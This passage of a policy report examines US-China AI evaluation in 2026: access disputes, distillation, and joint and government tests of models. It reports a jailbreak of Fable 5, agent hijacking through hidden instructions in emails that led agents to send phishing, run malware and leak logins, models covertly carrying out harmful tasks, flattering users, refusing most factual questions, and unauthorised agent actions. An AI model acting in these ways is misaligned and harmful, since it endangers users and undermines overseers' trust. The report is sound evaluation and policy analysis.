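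The difficulty with the Chinese argument is that a model that finds flaws in Chinese software can also find them in American software, and Anthropic would have had trouble limiting a foreign government to defensive use. A joint evaluation would have avoided some of this risk, but it would not have given China what it wanted. Chinese officials could have learned from it how dangerous Mythos was, even as the flaws in their own systems went unrepaired. Anthropic could have helped more by telling China about those flaws, without giving it the model.

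American industry figures were trying to persuade China not to publish the weights of its most powerful models, because hackers could then use them freely. Chinese officials remained sceptical. They were in an awkward position, because the United States was asking them to restrict Chinese models while American companies withheld their own strongest models from China.

### The June order on foreign nationals

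On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The order took away access that people already had, rather than refusing a request for new access.

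*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department sent the order.

The reasons for the order are less certain. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security without giving details. The company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It later said researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said less capable models could do the same.

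David Sacks, the presidential adviser, publicly claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been told about the jailbreak and had refused to fix it. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported a further reason: the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had got in.

All these accounts could be true. But the jailbreak does not explain why the order depended on nationality, because an American could have used the same technique. A suspicion about China explains this better, though the order also covered every other foreign country, which was much more than that suspicion required. Officials may have chosen the legal power they could use most quickly.

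The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend access to them.

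During the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised designated US government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and offered them computing power and staff to work alongside their testers. The dispute had been about foreign users, but foreign evaluators received no similar promise.

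The order could have interrupted an international evaluation. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but under the order its British staff could not have used either version. A host government can therefore stop a cross-border evaluation within hours, even if the developer and the testers both want to continue.

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that the United States now has, in practice, a licensing system for AI models, in which officials decide which models are open to the public and which are limited to approved users. On that view, a foreign evaluator needs permission from both the company and the US government.

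### The missed meetings in China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises the US Congress on how economic relations with China affect American security. In July 2026 it made its first official trip to China since 2019. Before leaving, the delegation asked to meet Chinese officials, scholars and industry leaders in fields including AI, robotics and biotechnology, according to the Commission's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

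In *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), the Commission's vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, said the delegation had been unable to secure many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading Chinese technology companies, and that this was "itself a data point". The Commission named no companies and gave no reasons. Some may have refused, while others may have failed to reply or to agree on a date.

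Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, called the missed meetings a refusal and reported that analysts saw them as part of Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. But it is not clear that the Chinese government told the companies to stay away, and they had good reasons of their own to do so. The Commission recommends laws to Congress, and its delegation arrived as the United States was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. An executive who spoke to the visitors might have given them information they could use to recommend new restrictions.

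Kuiken's data point is therefore weak, since companies with nothing to hide had much the same reasons to stay away. The delegation did discuss AI with Chinese officials, think tanks and some industry representatives, and the Commission says it will try to return at least once a year. A company's response to a narrower request, such as one to discuss how it tests for biological risks, would show more.

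### The British exception

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

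Neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly confirmed or explained the decision. Anthropic had not replied to ITPro when the article appeared. A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not deny the report but said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. According to the article, unnamed British officials were concerned about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

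Protectionism may explain why Anthropic withheld access, but OpenAI's cooperation shows that not all American companies had stopped working with the institute. Anthropic may have been short of time. The June order may also have made it more cautious about giving foreigners a model with relaxed safeguards, even without a new instruction from Washington. UK AISI's recently published findings about unauthorised behaviour by agents using Mythos 5 might have strained relations. No public evidence favours any of these explanations.

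The case shows that allies can also be turned away, so a refusal to a Chinese institute would not necessarily be due to rivalry. Voluntary access also gives an evaluator little protection. UK AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models but had no public right to test the next one, receive an explanation or appeal. Rival governments that want to repeat a test on later versions of a model would need to put that right in writing.

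### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

People can still meet when they cannot get access to models. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, citing Politico, reports that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

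Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing advanced AI development if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Her answers may have helped them understand Chinese opinion, but the American researchers could not check those answers against a Chinese company's records or models.

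There is no report that the visitors used or tested any OpenAI model. They entered a company building, but only to give a briefing, so OpenAI could receive them at little risk. Concordia was also less threatening than the American commission had been in China, because it was offering information and had no power to recommend sanctions.

The meeting in Singapore was a similar unofficial exchange until the think-tank representative asked for access to Mythos. Her request alarmed the White House, and further requests like it could make companies reluctant to attend such meetings. Organisers who want to discuss access to models might do better to put this on the agenda in advance, so that each company can consult its lawyers and government.

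### How distillation makes a test look like theft

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the activity had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

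According to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, the agencies said the companies had sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. These accusations were more detailed than earlier American ones. The claim about the Chinese government was a judgement about what was likely. The four companies did not immediately respond.

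China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as common practice around the world, including in the United States. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry instead attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

The charge of double standards has some support. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen and other models to train its own system. But Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning Alibaba has published its weights for others to run, while the American agencies were complaining about companies that allegedly got around restrictions on closed models. Distilling an open-weight model can be lawful, while distilling a closed one by a similar method can breach a contract.

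Joint evaluation poses a problem because a tester and a distiller do much the same thing. Both send a model many difficult questions and record its answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator sets 2,000 tasks and runs each one 50 times, because a model may fail repeatedly before it succeeds. The evaluator would then have 100,000 worked attempts. A competitor could remove the failures and train its own model on the rest. Whether that would be enough to transfer an ability depends on the task and on the model being trained.

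More thorough tests are also more useful to anyone trying to copy the model. If the evaluator has a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, someone could use its answers to train another model on material that ordinary customers cannot buy. If the evaluator also sees the model's written reasoning, they could use the record of how it reached those answers too. The developer can monitor the questions during the test but cannot easily find out what happens to the answers after they leave its computers.

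An American official receiving a Chinese institute's request after 8 September would therefore have reason to ask whether Alibaba or DeepSeek might obtain the results. A good reputation would only partly help the institute, because the advisory suggests that the Chinese government knew about the copying. Officials in Washington had already read the Singapore request as an attempt to acquire a model. Semafor also noted in June that China could try to copy Mythos through distillation if it had access.

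How much a test adds to the risk of distillation depends on the model. A distiller has little need for a joint evaluation of a model already sold to the public, because it can buy subscriptions. A test might be the only way for a rival to reach a restricted model such as Mythos, so the host has more to lose. Suspicion of distillation is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short test of a public model and a much stronger reason to refuse long, unsupervised access to a restricted one. Hosts could reduce the risk by letting foreign testers take home only scores, though the testers would then have to trust the host's record of the answers.

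### Warnings, bans and chip controls

MacCarthy reported in July that Chinese authorities had told users in China to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, claiming that security flaws allowed the United States to monitor users. He gave no technical details. American companies do not officially serve users in China, but many Chinese researchers had been reaching their models through intermediaries abroad, and the authorities had tolerated it. This traffic makes distillation harder to detect, because a researcher testing a model through an intermediary can look much like a company copying it.

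The fear of monitoring also applies to formal tests, because an American company may be able to read the questions that Chinese evaluators send to a model on its servers. The evaluators might suspect the company of studying their questions, while the company might suspect them of stealing answers.

At the end of August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that before any substantive discussion the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called for the participants to decide together how to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking, but its post was not a formal government demand. The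 talks went ahead in September, and neither government announced that the United States had supplied the proof.

Rival states would find it hard to agree on when distillation is a security issue and when it is a commercial one. Copying an American model to sell a cheaper chatbot is mainly a commercial matter, but copying its ability to break into computer networks affects national security. The same set of answers from the model might serve both purposes.

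MacCarthy proposes a technical solution in which a neutral standards body would define tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would apply them to American and Chinese models before release. Common tests would partly meet the demand for equal rules. They would not settle who should run the tests, because auditors would still collect answers that a competitor could use, and each government would want to know where those answers went.

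Meanwhile, both countries were adding restrictions. On 27 October the US Department of Energy said in a published notice that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. According to Global Times, the notice cited supply chain and data security risks. The order concerned government use, and American companies could still offer Chinese models to their customers. It would hinder safety testing only if it also prevented civilian agencies from testing DeepSeek on isolated machines.

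On 16 November the United States tightened its chip controls. According to the Turkish outlet A News, the new rules target smuggling and stop Chinese companies from renting high-end AI chips remotely in third countries. The rules have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese laboratories would have to rely more on domestic chips, and Alibaba said it was already training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips.

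The rules may make verification harder as a side effect. Foreign data centres that rent out chips have records of who used them and for how long, and investigators might be able to obtain those records. If Chinese companies move their computing from these centres to Chinese chips in data centres in China, outsiders will have fewer ways to estimate how much computing power they are using. Inspectors would then depend more on access to sites in China, which the Chinese government has more reason to refuse while the chip controls remain in force.

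On 4 December Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, criticised American restrictions in general, warning against a "technological iron curtain" and the abuse of export controls. He spoke more than two weeks after the new rules, and hours after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia told Congress that he believed smugglers were taking its chips to China.

Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and are capable of hacking. If it adopts them, American evaluators may need permission from the Chinese government, as well as from the developer, to test such a tool.

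## Evaluations carried out without visits

Evaluators can test many advanced models without entering the developer's country, because some developers publish their models' weights and others sell access over the internet. Between 2024 and 2026, the US government used published weights to test Chinese models, a network of governments tested models together, and two competing American companies tested each other's products.

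### American tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI can do this without the developers' help if the model weights are public. To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre sent no questions to Z.ai's service, so the company could not refuse the test or see its contents. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set up the model properly.

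The table lists five assessments that CAISI published between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with UK AISI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method.

| Model and report date | Benchmarks of ability | Result against American models | Safeguards and political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 13 | The best American model led on almost all | After a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
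| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 | About eight months behind | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 | Level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Refused none of 10 tasks that involved building software attacks |
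| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2, both on cyberattacks | Well behind the best models | Safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks |

In the first of these reports, CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents using American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

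GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's model. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to design attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, though fewer than the closed American ones. The DeepSeek result was therefore a poor predictor of how another Chinese company's model would perform nine months later.

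The GLM-5.2 tests also show how much the wording of a request matters. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. When CAISI gave it a software flaw and asked it to build a working attack step by step, it never refused. An evaluator who used only the openly malicious requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether. CAISI did not test such altered versions, so a determined attacker could get at least as much help as CAISI found, and possibly more.

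### The estimated lag and the choice of judge

To estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

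A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, these scores imply success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

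CAISI then compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models and found that it had about the same ability as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as American models that were only about two months older.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% of a set of mathematics competition problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 99%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another computer language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, they scored 46% and 79% respectively. A laboratory can therefore honestly report a small gap if it uses mainly mathematics and science tests, or a large one if it adds the other tests.

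CAISI weighted five fields equally, although its published table has three benchmarks for mathematics and only one for abstract reasoning, so the single reasoning test affects the estimate more than any one mathematics test. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 lists no test of abstract reasoning, so its estimate of a six-month lag is not strictly comparable with the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek. Some scores are also less reliable than they appear. CAISI ran only a sample of the hacking tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

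Estimates from elsewhere vary as much. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, collected estimates of three to nine months and suggested that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the gap. A 3% gap and a lag of several months can both be real, because the leading models score almost the same on easy tests. Rankings also go out of date quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September.

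Chinese readers have reason to doubt CAISI, an American government centre, as a judge of Chinese models. When it published its DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, praised an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". His department oversees CAISI and also sent the June order that barred foreigners from Mythos 5. The department has an interest in results that favour American products, and it could get them by choosing tests that suit those products, without falsifying any scores.

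CAISI has taken some precautions against this. It settled its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it has published findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

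CAISI's summaries can be harsher than its figures support. It called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% to DeepSeek V3.1's 36.7%, which many readers would not consider a modest improvement.

Two problems remain even if CAISI is entirely fair. It keeps PortBench and its security tests private so that developers cannot train for them, but this also prevents Chinese researchers from checking the results. CAISI also compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2, without any filters that Z.ai might add, with those of American models that had their companies' outer filters switched on. This comparison is right for judging what a criminal could do with downloaded weights, but less fair for judging the services that ordinary customers use. CAISI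 itself warns that testing those services might give different results.

The governments may also disagree about what counts as a fault. CAISI treats agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives as a risk, while China's compulsory tests screen for content that the party forbids. The same answer could lower a model's score in one country and raise it in the other. A shared test would have to leave out such questions, and could easily do so because they have little to do with whether a model can help attack a computer network.

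Better measurement may not settle the political argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that many people in Washington still believe China is catching up or winning, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Qian thinks this belief comes from anxiety about China and from confusing ambitions and resources with abilities. If Qian is right, an agreed estimate of how far China lags would have only a limited effect on how much restraint the United States would accept.

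### The international network of safety institutes

Governments that trust each other have found it hard to get the same result from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

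The American, British and Singaporean institutes held their first exercise in October and November 2024, testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They used three public benchmarks, including a set of primary school mathematics problems. The model got 96.4% of these problems right in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the three teams then shared their code and the records of the model's answers. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on response length. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

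Rivals who exchanged only their scores could not have found this cause. They might have taken the gap of 6.5 percentage points for incompetence or an attempt to make the model seem safer than it was. The teams resolved the discrepancy because each let the others examine its working, which is easy with school mathematics but much harder with questions about biological weapons.

A reading test produced a larger gap, though all three results were valid. The British team gave the model simple instructions, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent more time improving the instructions, and it scored 82.7. In Singapore's test it scored 77.5. The results measured different things, since the American figure was closer to the best the model could do. In a test for dangerous abilities, a host that wanted a low score could get one by putting little effort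 into the instructions.

Translation caused more trouble in the second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led and the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The members tested Mistral Large, from a French company, and Google's Gemma 2 with 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Other AI models graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades.

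The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in several of them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), reviewers also interpreted the grading criteria differently, even within a single language and despite detailed guides and long discussion. The results came from one run in each language, and some languages had few reviewers.

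The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The institutes used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Translators now had to decide which parts of a tool to translate, such as its name. Agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests, compared with about 99% for the models in the earlier conversational exercise. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two exercises used different models and topics, but the drop suggests that a model that gives safe answers may act unsafely when it has tools.

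Automated graders were again unreliable. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and they were more lenient than people in most languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that they cannot yet replace human graders in this kind of test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Rival states would therefore need enough reviewers with the right languages and security clearances, which could slow a joint test more than the computing would.

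In a separate part of the exercise, British, European and Australian testers gave two models hacking problems and varied the settings. One model became less accurate as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text each model could produce made almost no difference. But the models encountered faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low. If a rival government ran the test on its own computers, outsiders would struggle to tell such faults from deliberate obstruction.

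Member institutes did not all have the same role. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that the leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and annotated results, but it did not run the models. This division of work saves time among allies, but between rivals it would leave one side writing questions and trusting the other's record of the answers, so both would probably insist on running the tests themselves.

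The network also tested models in Mandarin in its second and third exercises, though no Chinese institute took part. Australia ran one set of the Mandarin tests. Chinese researchers can still use much of the work, because the members published their methods and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) analyses the Mandarin results separately. In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, with advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and recording tests. If American and Chinese officials exchange testing practices, as Treasury Secretary Bessent expects, they could easily start with this guide.

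### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Competing companies have gone a little further than the network, which tested open-weight models, by relaxing some safeguards on closed models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

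Anthropic and OpenAI each used the other's public API, the interface through which outside software sends questions to a model. Both companies switched off some of the filters around the models, so the level of access was querying with some safeguards removed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An AI agent built on Claude played users and invented situations in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. A Claude model then scored the tested models' behaviour, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

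No model from either company seemed severely misaligned, meaning that none appeared to pursue dangerous aims of its own. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with drugs, spyware or terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more. Every model except o3 had some problem with flattery, and some eventually encouraged users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

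OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were very good at protecting secret instructions from users who tried to extract them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The refusals reduced false answers but made the models less useful, and they were still often wrong when they did answer.

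Some of the differences between models came from the test software. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Claude models were better at secretly carrying out a harmful task, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its software, which did not keep the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. After allowing for the automated grader's mistakes, OpenAI found that Claude performed as well as o3 on one jailbreak test. Neither company claimed its figures allowed an exact comparison.

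Anthropic and OpenAI ran all their tests of each other's models through the public APIs, so neither examined the other's weights. Anthropic could not run tests that required the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's report quotes the reasoning of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also had no access to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August before the findings appeared, so the published findings did not cover OpenAI's newest model.

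The exchange shows that competitors can test each other and publish unflattering results without quarrelling. It is weaker evidence about governments, because both companies are American, could take a dispute to the same courts, and could already buy access to each other's models. Relaxing the filters was the main concession, and a rival government might not get even that.

Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination of this kind to remain a small part of their testing because it took so much organisation. They thought publishing tests for others to use would reach more developers. Rival governments could also exchange methods this way.

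### Chinese tests and unequal access

China's main state-led AI safety benchmark comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT launched it in April 2024 and works with a national industry alliance to bring in companies. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports a new round of tests for 2026 in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its author had earlier compared three Chinese safety evaluations and found that CAICT updated its own most regularly.

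Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has also tested foreign models. In July 2025 it published an assessment of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. Its researchers found that some models had reached warning levels but none had crossed the "red lines" the researchers had set in advance. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that later visited OpenAI, helped write the risk framework behind these tests. In November 2025 Concordia launched a platform that compares the risks of models from Chinese and foreign developers.

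These studies show that Chinese researchers can learn something about closed American models by asking them questions. But American testers can do much more with the leading Chinese models, because the weights are published. They can examine a model's internal workings, train it further, remove its refusals and repeat a question as often as they can afford. Chinese testers of a closed American model usually have only its answers, which they may have to get through an intermediary. The company can also change the model during the test or close their account.

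A limit on the number of questions matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who can make only 300 attempts has about a 26% chance of seeing it, compared with about 95% for one who can make 3,000. An American team with downloaded weights can make the extra attempts and pay only for the computing, while a Chinese team making them through an intermediary might appear to be distilling the model and lose its access.

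The asymmetry also affects negotiations. American officials have little reason to make concessions for permission to test Chinese models they can already download. Chinese officials would gain more from a reciprocal agreement, because it could give them access to American models they cannot otherwise test properly. They may see American caution about this as unfair, while the Americans can reply that nobody forced Chinese companies to publish their weights.

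### If China closes its best models

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and American testers depend on this business decision, which the companies could reverse. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that publishing helps the companies because wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company that withheld its best model's weights would lose some of this advantage, but it might do so to charge higher prices or because Beijing had restricted exports of models with strong hacking abilities.

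The test of Kimi K3 gives some idea of what American evaluators would lose. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes ran only a few tests, all on hacking. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on one 41-task benchmark and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

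The institutes still learned a good deal. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in, though their simulation had no defenders.

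If China closed its best models, outsiders could probably still run tests like these through a company's public service. But they could no longer examine the model's internals or train it further, and the company could monitor their work. American industry figures have urged China to stop publishing its strongest weights, which would make those models harder to misuse but also harder for CAISI to test. Closure might also make a reciprocal agreement more attractive to Washington, because each country would then have models that the other could not download.

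### What remains out of sight

An evaluator who downloads weights knows exactly which file was tested, but not whether the developer uses the same one. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be the version Z.ai offered its customers, but it had no direct way to check. Attested testing is meant to provide such a check. Published weights also do not show what a company has kept back. CAISI's scores would be the same whether or not Z.ai had a stronger model than GLM-5.2 in its laboratory.

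Testers can also learn little from a finished model about how its developer trained it. Answers that resemble an American model's are weak evidence of distillation, because many developers use similar data. An investigator would need access to a company's records and staff to learn whether it copied a competitor's outputs, how much computing it used, or whether something went wrong during training. These tests would miss a large training run that has not yet produced a public model.

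Military versions are hidden even when the original model is public. An army can download open weights, train the model further on classified data and connect it to its own weapons or intelligence systems without telling the developer. CAISI's tests of the public model would give a rough idea of the abilities the army started with, but could not show whether a military version existed, how far the army had improved those abilities or what it allowed the system to do.

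## American and Soviet measurements at nuclear test sites, 1986 to 1988

In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists took measurements at or near each other's nuclear test sites, which could reveal more about a rival's military sites than published model weights do. In 1986 a private American group set up instruments within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet site. In 1988 government weapons specialists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, using sensors in a hole close to the bomb. Instruments can measure the size of an explosion, but there is no unit for measuring the danger of an AI model, so the two cases are more useful for understanding how rivals gain access than how to test a model.

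The two governments wanted different agreements. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States had not ratified it and wanted stronger verification first. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a ban on all tests. He suspended Soviet testing in 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle.

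### Private stations in Kazakhstan

*Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) describes three American or international groups that were candidates to monitor the Soviet suspension. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators, could monitor it only if the United States also stopped testing. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey, a government agency, take part. The remaining candidate was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group that opposed nuclear testing.

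The NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986, six days after proposing the project. They planned three seismic stations, which record ground tremors, around the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three more around the Nevada Test Site. Cochran, the NRDC physicist who negotiated the agreement, wrote in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that the agreement's main purpose was to show that verification need not prevent a test ban. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an American export licence for the equipment in little more than a week.

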